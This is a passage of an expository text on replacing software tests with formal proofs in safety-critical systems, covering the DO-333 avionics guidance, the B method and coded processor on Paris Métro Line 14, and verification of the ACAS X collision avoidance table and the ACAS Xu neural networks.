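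According to Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, projects can spend up to seven times more on verification than on other development work. This verification seems to work, because Moy and Ledinot knew of no deaths since 1992 that anyone had attributed to software failing to implement its requirements. Errors found in service tend to be in the requirements themselves. A proof that code meets its requirements can therefore do little to improve the safety record, and manufacturers have mostly turned to proof to save money.

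### What DO-333 allows

DO-178B mentioned formal methods only as a possible alternative, so an applicant who wanted credit for a proof had to persuade the regulator from scratch. Airbus managed this for the A380, but Joyce says it was apparently "not a trivial matter". Other companies complained that nobody had objective criteria for judging a formal methods project. In 2005, the committee revising DO-178B set up a formal methods group, whose work became DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C.

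Several members of that group explained the draft in a 2010 paper, *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* (Brown, Delseny and colleagues). According to the paper, an analysis counts as formal only if it is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it may be false. This excludes many useful tools that find some bugs but miss others.

| Usual evidence | What a proof may do | What people still have to do |
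|---|---|---|
| Reviews of requirements and design | Show that each level satisfies the one above, without contradictions | Review whether the formal statements match the original text, and whether requirements added during design are justified |
| Review of source code against low-level requirements | Replace the review | Look for code that serves no requirement |
| Tests of executable code against requirements | Replace some of the tests | Show that the proof still holds after compilation, and run the remaining tests |
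| Tests of running time and memory use | Replace them with calculated upper limits | Justify what the calculation assumes about the processor |

Unlike Defence Standard 00-55, DO-333 lets an applicant offer a proof in place of a test, objective by objective. EASA expects the applicant's certification plan to state which objectives apply to which components and how the applicant will meet them. Nuclear regulators have no list of objectives for which a proof may replace a test.

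A formal model usually leaves out some detail. DO-333 allows this if the model is a conservative representation, meaning that anything true of the model is also true of what it represents. Joyce's example is a system that switches electrical power on and off in response to three inputs. Input x turns the power on, y can also turn it on, and z turns it off. An engineer who simplifies the model by deleting y could prove that after z the power stays off until the next x, which is false of the real system. A conservative model could also omit y, but it would let the power come on at any time after z. The engineer could then no longer prove that the power stays off after z, but could still prove that after x it stays on until z, which is true.

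The formal version of an English requirement must be conservative too, and to check this a reviewer has to compare a formula with a sentence. Brown and colleagues warn that this comparison may be difficult if the two are very different. Joyce was also unsure what evidence would satisfy a regulator that a model is conservative.

### What replaces structural coverage

A proof does not run the program, so it has no structural coverage to measure. DO-333 replaces the measurement with four objectives that serve the same purposes.

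The applicant must cover every requirement completely and justify every assumption used in a proof, such as that a sensor reading stays within a certain range. The set of requirements must also be complete, specifying an output for every input condition and the conditions for every output. Tools can check much of this, as they could for the tables at Darlington, but they cannot detect that a needed function was left out of the requirements entirely.

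The other two objectives concern code that does more than it should. The applicant has to show that each output depends only on the inputs the requirements specify, and find any code that can never run. DO-333 leaves the search for such code to reviews or analysis "other than formal". If the applicant cannot show that the requirements are complete, it has to go back to structural coverage, and therefore to tests.

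The group that wrote DO-333 concluded that applicants could practically establish coverage of any one component by proof or by testing, but not by a mixture. An applicant who proves nine of a component's ten low-level requirements and tests the tenth would therefore still need test-based coverage of the whole component. Joyce worried that applicants without a good substitute for coverage might have to do almost as much testing as before.

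### From source code to executable code

Most proofs of what a program does concern its source code, so DO-333 requires the applicant to show that the proved properties still hold after compilation, an objective it calls property preservation. DO-178C already requires some of this work at level A, where engineers must check any code added by the compiler that they cannot trace back to the source.

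One way to show property preservation is to study how the compiler treats each construct that the project's coding rules allow. *Formal Analysis and Verification of Airborne Software Based on DO-333* (2020) describes this for an air data computer. The engineers wrote sample programs containing every permitted construct, compiled them with the project's own compiler and settings, and traced the result back to the source by hand. They found extra code that the compiler had inserted to handle exceptions and check array bounds. Other projects can reuse the analysis. But it assumes that the compiler treats a construct the same way in a large program as in a small sample, and random testing of compilers has exposed many bugs that careful engineers would not have predicted.

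A second way is to use a compiler that has itself been proved correct. *Formalise to automate*, by Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, describes how Airbus was introducing one such compiler, CompCert, for level A software. Using CompCert makes the manual tracing unnecessary and allows the code to be optimised, although CompCert's own trusted base remains.

Moy (2017), in *Formal program verification in avionics certification*, proposes a cheaper method for programs in SPARK, the Ada-based language that Praxis used for SHOLIS. Engineers compile the formal requirements into the program as run-time checks and then run the integration tests, which exercise the components together. If the compiler had changed the meaning of a function, a check that had been proved to succeed would probably fail. The engineers then run the tests again without the checks to confirm that the outputs are the same. Moy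 says that this would expose a compiler error "with very high probability", but he does not calculate the probability, and the tests cover only some of the possible inputs.

Engineers can also prove each compilation correct afterwards. This is usually less work than proving the compiler itself correct, but they have to repeat it for every program.

An applicant can avoid the problem by analysing the executable code directly, as Airbus does for running time and memory use. *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) explains why DO-333 adds objectives about the use of formal methods to its tables for requirements, design and source code, but not to its table for executable code. The paper comes from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group set up by RTCA and EUROCAE, and is not official policy. According to the Forum, a proof does not change what the applicant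 has to show about the executable code. The extra objective, FM-10, is in the next table, which covers the checks on the verification itself. So a proof about executable code earns credit against the same objectives as a test, but the applicant also has to justify the method. According to Brown and colleagues, that means showing that the notation is precise, the analysis is sound and the assumptions are reasonable.

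Some tests are still needed whatever the applicant proves. Brown and colleagues write that testing "will always remain mandatory" and will be the main way to verify executable code. Even a proof about executable code depends on a description of the processor, which may be incomplete, as CompCert's was. *Applying Formal Proof Techniques to Avionics Software* assigns real-time behaviour and hardware access to integration tests on the final computer. Those tests also help catch compiler errors, which matters because few applicants qualify the compiler.

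### One function worked through

An air data computer calculates quantities such as airspeed from the pressure of the air outside. One function in the 2020 study checks whether the total pressure reading, which comes from a tube facing into the airflow, is valid. In a simplified version, the function runs once per cycle. A reading over the limit may be a passing glitch, so the function repeats the last value and still marks it as valid. At the tenth such reading in a row, it marks the pressure as invalid and outputs a fixed value.

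The engineer first writes this low-level requirement as a contract, which states what the function may assume when it starts and what must be true when it ends. Let n be the number of consecutive readings over the limit before this cycle, capped at 10. The contract assumes that n is between 0 and 10.

| Reading | n before | Pressure marked as | Value output | n after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the limit | Any | Valid | The reading | 0 |
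| Over the limit | 0 to 8 | Valid | Last cycle's value | n + 1 |
| Over the limit | 9 or 10 | Invalid | Fixed value | 10 |

The rows do not overlap, they cover every case, and each one specifies every output, so the contract is complete.

Suppose the programmer stores n in a single byte, which holds numbers up to 255, and forgets to stop the count at 10. The code adds 1 for each reading over the limit and marks the pressure as invalid if the result is 10 or more. A unit tester might try a normal reading, nine readings over the limit, a tenth, and another normal one. The outputs are all correct, and the tests run every line and every branch. But if the sensor stays broken, the 256th reading over the limit takes the byte from 255 back to 0, and the function marks the pressure as valid for ten cycles.

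A proof tool would find this mistake by working backwards from the contract. The last row requires n to be 10 at the end. The code adds 1, so n must have been 9 at the start. But the row also allows n to start at 10, so the proof fails. Once the programmer makes the count stop at 10, the tool can prove all three rows for every possible reading.

The proof still assumes that n is between 0 and 10 at the start of each cycle. If n is 0 when the computer starts, each row keeps it in that range, provided no other code changes it. The engineer needs a separate data flow analysis to show that no other code does.

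The proof replaces the unit tests and the review of the code against the contract, but not the integration test. In that test, engineers feed a signal over the limit into the actual computer, first for nine cycles and then for ten. This could reveal a wrongly scaled input, a cycle that lasts twice as long as planned, or another program that ignores the invalid mark. Neither the proof nor the test can show that ten cycles is the right length of time to wait.

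The study's full module checks 15 quantities, including this one. Its formal specification contains about 72 properties and took about two person-weeks.

### Airbus and Dassault

Airbus began moving formal verification from research into its avionics teams in 2001. It calls the method in the example "unit proof", and has used it in place of unit tests for parts of the critical software on the A380, A400M and A350. Engineers write the contracts during detailed design, programmers write the functions in C, and a tool tries to prove that each function meets its contract. In *Formal Verification Workbench for Airbus Avionics Software*, Duprat, Favre-Felix and Souyris note that unit proof changed only the design phase and the unit checks in the development process.

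Airbus still analyses the compiled code, and it runs integration tests because its high-level requirements are informal. Moy and Ledinot report that even with this extra work, unit proof takes less effort than unit testing, mainly because engineers can rerun the proofs automatically after a change. They don't say how much less. Their co-authors included an Airbus engineer, and Moy worked for a company that sells proof tools.

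In a later account, Brahmi and colleagues, also largely from Airbus, report that verification had reached about 70% of the cost of developing avionics software. Airbus's targets were to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75% and to have the tool prove more than 95% of the necessary statements without help. These targets show what Airbus expected from proof, but not what it achieved.

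In this newer process, engineers either prove a function or test it to the required structural coverage, in line with DO-333's rule against mixing the two within a component. They generally prove ordinary C code and test assembly code. Both methods use the same formal requirement, either as the theorem to prove or as the test oracle. Engineers can therefore switch easily between methods, but neither method would catch a mistake in the requirement. Airbus uses other tools to check the proofs' assumptions, including that arithmetic never overflows and that rounding errors are small enough to ignore.

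Dassault Aviation used formal analysis to check how the flight control software of its Falcon business jets copes with abnormal inputs. Engineers wanted to show that a few hundred conditions always hold in each piece of software, which had about 50,000 lines of code. One technique, which tracks the range of values each variable can take, proved about 85% of the conditions, and theorem provers handled the rest. Setting up the analysis took an expert about a month, and it then saved about a person-month on each new release.

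Moy and Ledinot present this as a replacement for robustness tests, but they also say that Dassault had never used tests for this. Its engineers had previously argued by hand that the conditions would hold. The saving is therefore evidence that a proof can replace a manual analysis, but we can infer little from it about how many tests a proof can replace.

### Sixteen errors in tested software

The 2020 air data computer study is one of the few published studies to apply DO-333 to a whole level A program. The engineers checked 1,049 properties across 12 modules and found 16 errors in software that had already been tested, including code that could never run and inconsistencies in the requirements and design.

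The study concludes that formal methods find errors that testing cannot, such as unreachable code. But structural coverage analysis is partly meant to find such code, since no test can execute it. The earlier testing may therefore have fallen short of level A requirements, in which case the 16 errors do not show how proof compares with a full test campaign. The engineers recommend formal methods as a supplement to testing because of the time and skill the methods require.

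NASA commissioned worked examples from Boeing and Rockwell Collins to help applicants and regulators. In *Formal methods case studies for DO-333*, Cofer and Miller (2014) applied three kinds of formal analysis to a two-channel flight guidance system, focusing on what evidence each kind produces and which objectives it could satisfy. NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* states that the examples are not a complete certification effort, so they cannot serve as a precedent for an approval.

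### Qualifying the proof tool

If a proof replaces a test, a faulty proof tool, such as IronFleet's build tool, could miss an error that the test would have caught. DO-178C therefore requires the applicant to qualify any tool whose output it uses to drop or reduce other checks, unless somebody verifies that output separately. DO-330 contains the rules for qualifying tools. The tools in the air data computer study were not qualified, so the engineers had to review the results by hand.

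Proof tools had rarely been qualified when NASA commissioned Rockwell Collins and the University of Iowa to study the process between 2014 and 2016. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes a simulated qualification of Kind 2, a model checker (a tool that explores all the possible behaviours of a model). The researchers also investigated a way to avoid qualifying the whole tool. Kind 2 would write out its proof step by step as a certificate, and a separate program would check each step. The applicant would then need to qualify only that program, which can be much simpler than Kind 2 because checking a proof is easier than finding one. This approach might have helped at Darlington, where nobody had qualified the theorem prover.

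Even a qualified tool can be a burden, because the qualification applies only to particular settings on a particular kind of computer. Airbus found that the number of combinations to document and maintain became unmanageable, so it built software that detects an unqualified combination and runs the qualification tests automatically. A small supplier is unlikely to do the same. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of another model checker's development, still lists tool qualification as the most significant gap.

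### Why few companies have followed Airbus

In 2017, five years after the new documents took effect, Moy wrote that no certification project had yet acknowledged using DO-333. He attributed this to a lack of agreement about how to apply it. Airbus had already obtained credit for proofs under the earlier standard, DO-178B. EASA lets companies continue using formal methods processes that it accepted on an earlier certified project, if they meet certain other conditions. This helps Airbus but not newcomers, who have no accepted process to continue.

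Cost is another obstacle. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), based on interviews with practitioners, reports that verification often fails a cost-benefit analysis and that people want mature tools that fit into their existing work. A company has to write its low-level requirements formally and train its engineers before it can drop any tests. An easier way to save money is to use formal tools to generate test cases, which Collins Aerospace and Rolls-Royce have done, according to *Software is infrastructure* (2025). The regulator then receives the usual kind of evidence, and the company does not need to argue that a proof can replace it.

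It also matters what a human auditor will accept. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes CopilotVerifier, a tool for programs that monitor an aircraft in flight and warn of dangerous conditions. NASA engineers write these monitors in a language called Copilot, which a compiler translates into C. For each monitor, CopilotVerifier tries to prove that the C program behaves the same way as the original. During development, it exposed several bugs in the compiler, including one that gave the sign of zero as 1 instead of 0.

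Scott and colleagues note that DO-333 provides guidance on formal methods but that there are few examples of their successful use in safety-critical practice. They expect auditors to have trouble with their proofs, which consist of many long logical formulas written for a machine. Even a simple thermostat program needs 49 proofs. They therefore added a setting that attaches a plain description to each proof, such as that a stored temperature matches the value in the original program. An engineer can then arrange the proofs in a diagram that leads from the overall claim down to each formula, with the assumptions marked. This fits the observation in *ESBMC* that auditors read structured safety cases rather than raw verification results.

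An auditor would have many questions about the proof's assumptions. CopilotVerifier assumes that the Clang compiler is correct and checks the program with Clang's optimisations turned off. Users may turn them on for the version that flies, but they then have to rely on Clang to optimise correctly. The proof therefore leaves much of the property preservation objective unmet.

NASA's Langley Research Center has flown monitors checked in this way on drones. The team justified the flights with the proof that the C code was correct, and with randomised tests and memory measurements to show that the monitors would not crash or use too much time or memory. The drones were experimental aircraft, so the flights are not a precedent for airliners. Scott and colleagues plan to work with auditors on the format of the evidence, but do not yet report an auditor's verdict.

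## Paris Métro Line 14: proof in place of unit tests

Paris's driverless Line 14, called Météor during construction, opened on 15 October 1998 with safety software that had no unit tests. It had run on that software for 13 years when aviation's rules on replacing tests with proofs appeared in 2011. The line was 7.2 km long, and its trains ran as little as 85 seconds apart and carried up to 25,000 passengers an hour in each direction. RATP, the company that runs the Paris metro, describes the line in *Métro automatique* (2025) as the world's first high-capacity line to run fully automatically with no staff on board.

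### Why the operator wanted a proof

RATP had learned to distrust tests on an earlier project, SACEM, a train control system that entered service on a suburban line in the late 1980s. RATP's head of safety and reliability recalls that trials on the track first revealed unsafe behaviour after validation had ended (Bonvoisin (2016), in *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP*). Experts then rewrote the specification mathematically and proved the code against it, partly by hand. They found about 20 errors, and the system opened a year late (Pelhate (2001), in *B*). Ten of the bugs were unsafe and had been missed by the test-based process (Dmitrieva (2014), in *Formal methods for Safety Assessment of Critical Software at RATP*).

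For Météor, RATP wanted the proof to come with the software. In 1993 it paid for the development of Atelier B, a set of tools for the B method, which one of the SACEM experts had invented. In 1995 it required its supplier, Matra Transport International (later part of Siemens), to use B for the software that keeps trains apart and within their speed limits.

### From a safety rule to a program

In the B method, engineers write the specification, the design and the program in one mathematical language, and prove that each version agrees with the one before. The method suits code that runs from start to finish without interruption. On Line 14, it did not cover the underlying operating software or real-time behaviour.

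Dolle (2007), in *Le CBTC*, an article by a Siemens engineer, gives a small example. The rule is that a train in a forbidden zone must trigger its emergency brake. The first, abstract model treats the train and the zone as sets of positions along the track:

brake on ⇔ train ∩ zone ≠ ∅

The brake is on exactly when the two sets overlap. This property is an invariant, meaning that it must hold after every operation. An operation that moved the train without recalculating the brake command could break the invariant, so its proof would fail.

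The next step, refinement, replaces abstract ideas with ones that a computer can handle. Suppose the train covers positions a to b and the zone covers c to d. The detailed model compares these four numbers in a series of branches, such as "if the train ends before the zone begins, leave the brake off". For each branch, the tool generates a proof obligation, a statement that must be true for the branch to agree with the abstract model. This example has eight obligations, including one for the case in which no branch applies.

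Dolle writes the condition for that branch as b ≤ c and leaves its proof to the reader. The proof fails when b equals c, because the end of the train is then on the first point of the zone, so the sets overlap and the brake should be on. The condition should be b < c. The error may be a misprint or a deliberate trap. A tester who tried one train well short of the zone and another well inside it would not have noticed it.

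A tool then translates the final model into the programming language Ada. For Météor's safety software, Pelhate gives these totals:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| B components | 1,150 |
| Lines of B | 115,000 |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 |
| Lines of Ada | 86,000 |

A 2014 mailing-list post, *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, adds that 8.1% of the proofs needed human guidance, which took 7.1 person-months. That is about 2,250 proofs, or about 16 per working day. The tool completed the rest automatically. The 7.1 person-months don't include writing the models, but Pelhate says B software costs about the same overall as software developed with conventional methods.

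According to Bonvoisin, the software had not needed modification between the line's opening and 2016. Dolle reported in 2007 that nobody had found an anomaly in any software Siemens had developed this way. Both worked for companies with a stake in the method, and a clean record cannot rule out a fault that no train has triggered. Even so, the software had a much better start than SACEM's.

### Which tests went and which stayed

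Siemens dropped all unit tests and some integration tests. A unit test compares a piece of code with its detailed design, and Dolle argues that the proof and a duplicated translation into Ada already cover that step. Dmitrieva's slides list integration tests among those that Météor eliminated, but Pelhate's diagram of the process still includes the ones that join B code to other code. The integration tests that Siemens dropped were presumably those between proved components. Keeping the tests that join proved code to unproved code was sensible, given how many bugs Fonseca and colleagues later found where the two meet.

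Functional tests of the complete software were also kept. Siemens writes them from the ordinary-language specification, never from the formal model, so a mistake made while formalising a requirement does not carry over into the tests' expected results. A mistake in the specification itself would still affect both the model and the tests.

The proof also needed checking, because developers can give Atelier B's prover extra rules for difficult proof obligations, and one false rule could let it "prove" a false statement. When RATP automated Line 1 with the same kind of software, CLEARSY, the company that sells Atelier B, carried out a "second look" in 2009. Its engineers reread the models and the Ada code, verified the added rules, validated the tests and reran the proof.

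| What could go wrong | What guards against it |
|---|---|
| The formal model misstates a requirement | Rereading against the text, functional tests written from the text |
| A false rule lets the prover accept an error | Independent review of added rules, a rerun of the proof |
| The translation into Ada changes the program | Two independent translators |
| The compiler or processor makes an error | The coded processor |
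| Proved and unproved code do not fit together | Integration tests |
| The software runs too late | Hardware that starts it at fixed intervals |
| The description of the track is wrong | Separate checks of the track data |

The item in the last row became harder to manage as systems grew. *Formally Checking Large Data Sets in the Railways* (2012) reports that Météor's engineers kept software and track data in one B project, but that proving properties of large data sets this way can become a "nightmare". RATP now uses a separate tool, OVADO, that evaluates each safety property directly on a line's data.

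### The coded processor

The coded processor, which SACEM's developers created in the 1980s, checks the program's execution while the trains are running. It stores each safety-related variable X as two whole numbers, the ordinary value X_F and a control value:

X_C = −(2ᵏ · X_F mod A) + B_X + D

Here k and A are fixed numbers. The first term depends on the ordinary value, so if interference alters that value in memory, the two numbers will almost certainly stop matching. B_X is a signature that depends on the variable and on the operations applied to it. D changes in every computing cycle, which exposes a value left over from an earlier cycle.

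Signatures can expose compiler errors. Suppose a program should add a distance with signature 17 to a correction with signature 40, and that adding two values also adds their signatures. The result should have signature 57. If the compiled program fetches a variable with signature 23 instead of the correction, the result has signature 40, which is wrong even though the sum may look plausible.

A separate tool works out the expected signatures from the source code in advance. At the end of each cycle, a purpose-built hardware device compares them with the actual ones and, if they differ, forces every output to its most restrictive setting. With A at around 10¹⁴, an incorrect value has roughly a 10⁻¹⁴ chance of passing. Dolle says this keeps the whole control system of New York's Canarsie line below 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour.

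Engineers can calculate this rate from the size of the numbers used in the coding, although no test could demonstrate it. The rate covers only errors in compiling and running the program. If the program correctly implements a wrong requirement, its signatures will still be valid.

The calculation also assumes that the compiler and the signature tool do not make matching mistakes. This is fairly easy to believe because the two programs do different jobs, but the assumption is weaker for the two translators, which do the same job. *Formally verified source code optimization for safety critical software* (Ouédraogo, Ilik and Straßburger, 2023) describes the current process, in which one translator's output goes to the compiler and the other's to the signature tool, so an error in either translator produces a mismatch. The translators could still share a mistake, as the programs in Knight and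 Leveson's experiment did, but the final B model already resembles an ordinary program, so their developers have less to misunderstand.

### Who accepted the evidence

RATP has its own independent assessors, who check suppliers' safety cases and do further analysis wherever they consider a supplier's method weak. Two outside bodies, INRETS (a French public research institute) and TÜV InterTraffic (a German inspection company), certified the industrial version of the coded processor.

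The state was less well equipped. According to a government report published by Vie publique, the state's inspection services still worked under an obsolete 1942 decree, and a plan to base central technical support at INRETS had failed. In reply to a written question from the deputy Bruno Bourg-Broc, the transport ministry announced a decree that would require state authorisation before construction and again before opening. It would also require a safety review by a state-approved body independent of the client and the builders. In the 1990s, therefore, RATP, which had paid for the proof tool, seems to have been mainly responsible for judging the proof in detail.

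RATP could no longer impose B because European procurement rules required open competition, so its tenders asked for B or a method with demonstrably equal proving power. Some suppliers chose methods without proof, and from 2010 RATP began proving properties of their finished software itself. According to Bonvoisin, every use of this approach, called PERF, revealed unsafe bugs that the suppliers' conventional validation had missed. Replacing validation tests with these proofs also cut the total validation work by about a quarter. RATP reported these results for its own method, but they come from several suppliers' products.

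### What the European standard credits

Like Defence Standard 00-56, railway standards use integrity levels from 1 to 4. Level 4 requires a hazard rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour for each function, according to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Software suppliers meet their level mainly by using approved techniques. The current list is in CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023) (EN 50716), which replaces EN 50128. In Slovakia, for example, EN 50128 lapsed on 30 October 2026, according to ÚNMS SR's *Railway Applications* (2024).

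EN 50716 "highly recommends" formal proof of software components at levels 3 and 4, so a supplier who omits it must justify the alternative. But running the software in tests is mandatory at these levels. Both approved combinations of techniques include testing and coverage measurement, along with either formal proof or static analysis, so a proof can replace static analysis but not testing.

That is less credit than RATP gave. Suppliers who want to omit unit tests can still point to a note that allows later tests of the integrated software to provide component coverage. They can also propose a different combination, which the assessor may accept if they justify it. An approved combination is safer commercially, because the assessor has to accept it and may check only that the supplier applied it correctly. For track data, the standard highly recommends proof at levels 3 and 4, but neither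 approved combination includes it.

The same standard rates machine learning "not recommended" in the architecture of safety-related software at levels 1 to 4, though a supplier may use it with a written justification. EVS's *Railway Applications* (2026) describes a draft amendment that would clarify this rule without relaxing it.

### Proofs about the whole railway

A proof that software meets its requirements does not show that those requirements are enough to keep trains apart. New York City Transit asked for a proof of this broader claim when it ordered a new control system for its Flushing line. CLEARSY set out to prove that trains cannot collide, derail on an unlocked switch or exceed their speed limits.

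In *New York Metro Flushing line System level formal verification*, Sabatier and Burdy (2013) explain that the proof represents each part of the railway by assumed properties. These parts include the on-board computer, existing relays and the mechanical behaviour of the train on the rails. Such proofs also cover operating procedures, according to *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2020). A proof might assume that a train always brakes at some minimum rate, and that staff confirm a section is empty before sending a train into it.

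A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Scalability of Formal Methods* described the main result as a "Book of assumptions". The book is useful to an assessor because each assumption becomes something a particular supplier, maintenance team or training department must guarantee. The proof does not establish that they will, and CLEARSY (2013) called the proof one element of the safety assessment.

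RATP commissioned a similar proof for Octys, another control system. Because Octys's parts can come from different manufacturers, it is hard to be sure that the safety argument is complete. CLEARSY (2021) reports that the company finished the proof for Lines 3 and 5. CLEARSY's *A world first* (2025) announced that Atelier B had been certified for system proofs at level 4, a kind of tool approval that Darlington's theorem prover lacked.

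### Why rail gave a proof so much credit

The safety rules are unusually simple. An engineer can compare "the train overlaps the zone" with its formula and see that they agree. This is much harder for a rule about how an aircraft should recover from a stall.

A stopped train is also usually safe, so the coded processor can respond to any mismatch by stopping the train, without working out what went wrong. An airliner has no equivalent safe state. A reactor does, yet nuclear regulators still require full testing whatever the licensee has proved, so having a safe state cannot fully explain why proof could replace unit tests on Line 14.

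RATP's position probably mattered more. It had seen testing miss dangerous bugs, it employed people who could read the proofs, and it would run the trains afterwards. The Canadian nuclear regulator had no comparable experience before Darlington. But RATP had also funded the method and imposed it on its supplier, so it was not a neutral judge of the results. This makes the outside certification and the later "second look" more valuable.

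Line 14 runs on a closed track with doors along the platform edges. Its designers knew where every switch was and how every train braked, and they could keep most other things off the track. The proof still depended on assumptions about the surroundings, but RATP controlled most of them and could check them.

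## Aircraft collision avoidance: a verified neural network in an unverified loop

Aircraft, unlike metro trains on a closed track, encounter other pilots, so a proof about a collision avoidance system depends on assumptions about those pilots' behavior that nobody can enforce.

The FAA began developing the first such system, TCAS, after a series of mid-air collisions in the 1970s, and all large airliners must now carry it. ACAS X is the FAA's newer family of systems. One version tells the pilots of large aircraft how fast to climb or descend, and another, ACAS Xu, tells drones when to turn. Both are meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

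### A table of advice, and networks to replace it

ACAS X takes its advice from a table that engineers compute in advance. They divide encounters into a grid of states, each with a particular distance, relative height, set of speeds and previous advisory. They give near collisions a large negative score, and alerts a small one because pilots will not accept a system that keeps interrupting them. A computer then works backwards from the end of each encounter to find the expected total score of every advisory in every state.

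Suppose a near collision scores −10,000 and an alert −1. If the chance of a near collision is one in 1,000 without an alert and one in 10,000 with one, the expected scores are −10 and −2, so the system alerts. If the chance without an alert is only one in 100,000, staying silent scores −0.1 and an alert scores −1 at best, so the system stays silent. The table therefore allows a little risk by design, so no one could prove that it always gives the safest advice.

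The ACAS Xu table takes up more than 2 GB, which may be too much for certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks to approximate it in less than 3 MB. A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple arithmetic units, and its settings, called weights, are learned in training rather than set by a programmer. The 45 networks were an experiment, but they have become a standard test case for verification researchers.

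### Proving when advice is safe

The first proofs were about the version for large aircraft, which uses a table and no networks. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) identifies the intruder positions for which a given piece of advice is safe.

Suppose ACAS X tells a pilot in level flight to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more, about 8 feet per second squared. Let v be the required climb rate and a the acceleration. Once the aircraft has reached the required rate, its height gain after t seconds is at least

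vt − v²/2a

Here the aircraft climbs 25t − 39 feet in t seconds. If the intruder is flying level at the same height, the aircraft needs about 5.6 seconds to get 100 feet above it, or 10.6 seconds if the pilot stays level for five seconds before reacting. The advice is safe if at least that much time remains before the two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally.

Jeannin and colleagues used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to show that such regions are safe for every permitted response, including faster climbs. Safe here means that if the intruder starts inside the region and the pilot follows the advice, no near collision ever occurs. They assume that both aircraft keep a steady course and horizontal speed, and that the intruder climbs or descends at a constant rate. *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) later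 treated the encounter as a two-player game, so that the intruder may also change course.

Jeannin and colleagues then compared their regions with the real table, which has 648 billion states, in a computation that took eight days on a cluster. Among about 196 billion states with no earlier advisory in force, they found roughly 15 billion in which the table's advice failed their safety condition even though another advisory would have met it. Many of these were harmless, because ACAS X often starts with mild advice and strengthens it later. They therefore proved a second set of regions, for advice that a later advisory can still correct. This reduced the number of suspicious states to between 32 million and 900 million, depending on how quickly they assumed the pilot would react and accelerate.

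In one case from the first comparison, an aircraft climbing at 1,980 feet per minute would have passed safely above a descending intruder. The table's advisory was not to climb, and following it by levelling off would have caused a near collision unless a later advisory corrected the first. The ACAS X team had independently found the same behaviour in simulation and was already addressing it.

Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test rather than a verification. It covers only the grid points, while real aircraft are nearly always between them, and it assumes perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions. In practice, the proof served as a test oracle that improved the testing without shortening it. The developers turned many of the suspicious states into stress tests for the complete system, which resolved many of them by issuing further advisories.

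### Proving properties of the networks

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examines the drone networks. Each network has five inputs (the distance, two angles and two speeds), 300 units in six layers, and five outputs, one score for each possible advisory. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

A unit is on when its input is positive, and it then outputs that input. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. If an analyst knew which units were on, the network would reduce to linear equations, and a standard algorithm could determine whether any permitted input leads to a forbidden output. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns. The researchers' tool, also called Reluplex, rules out most of them by narrowing the range of values each unit can receive. For example, a unit that receives x − 2, with x between 3 and 5, is always on. The tool splits the problem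 into cases only when it cannot settle a unit with less computation.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, each on anywhere from one network to more than 40. Six held on every network they tried. Another held on 41 of 45 networks, and the tool timed out on the other four. The tool also timed out on the property that a network never advises a strong turn when the vertical separation is large. One failed check revealed a disagreement between a network and the original table, and the developers planned to fix it by retraining.

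The other failure was in the specification. The property required that, for a distant, slow intruder, "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers later judged this acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. They may well be right, but a regulator should ask for written reasons when an applicant drops a requirement after failing it.

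The proved properties are also much narrower than they sound. One, which holds on all 42 networks tested, is that the network will not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is almost directly ahead and approaching, at a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet. It covers only cases where the drone flies at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more. At those speeds, the two aircraft would meet in less than a second. Even a strong turn, at three degrees per second, would move the drone only about 20 feet sideways in that time, so a network could satisfy this property without ever giving a useful warning.

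Each property also concerns a single run of a network, but avoiding a collision takes a sequence of runs, with the drone turning between them. Katz and colleagues left it to later work to show that following the advice avoids collisions.

### The network and the aircraft together

Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the whole loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. Once a second, a network receives the positions and speeds and issues an advisory, and the drone turns accordingly. They assumed perfect sensors, instant and exact turns, and an intruder flying straight at constant speed, all of which favoured the system.

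They rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network, so they had to run it on only a finite number of inputs. They then worked backwards from every possible near collision to check whether an encounter that began outside the system's range of about ten nautical miles could lead to it. The first grid divided the near collisions into 1,267,200 groups. The search found unsafe encounters within a minute, and replaying them without the rounding also produced near collisions.

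In one case, a fast intruder approached a slow drone and the turn came too late. In another, the drone was already moving out of the intruder's path when the network turned it back into that path. In a third, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near collision. At that moment, the angle to the intruder had jumped from −180° to 180°, which are the same direction but very different inputs to the network.

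Bak and Tran proved safety for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, but only for the version with rounded inputs. Just below that range, at 964 feet per second, they found a near collision in the original system. A manufacturer could build the rounding into the product so that the proof applied. The system would then behave like a large lookup table and lose some performance.

| Work | What it analysed | What it proved | What remained open |
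|---|---|---|---|
| Jeannin and colleagues | A model of two aircraft and a pilot | Advice given inside certain regions prevents a near collision | Whether the table gives only such advice |
| Katz and colleagues | Single runs of 45 networks | Some outputs never occur for stated ranges of inputs | Whether a sequence of advisories keeps the aircraft apart |
| Bak and Tran | Networks and aircraft in a loop, with rounded inputs | No near collision, if the drone is fast enough | Slower drones (some unsafe), noisy sensors, intruders that turn |

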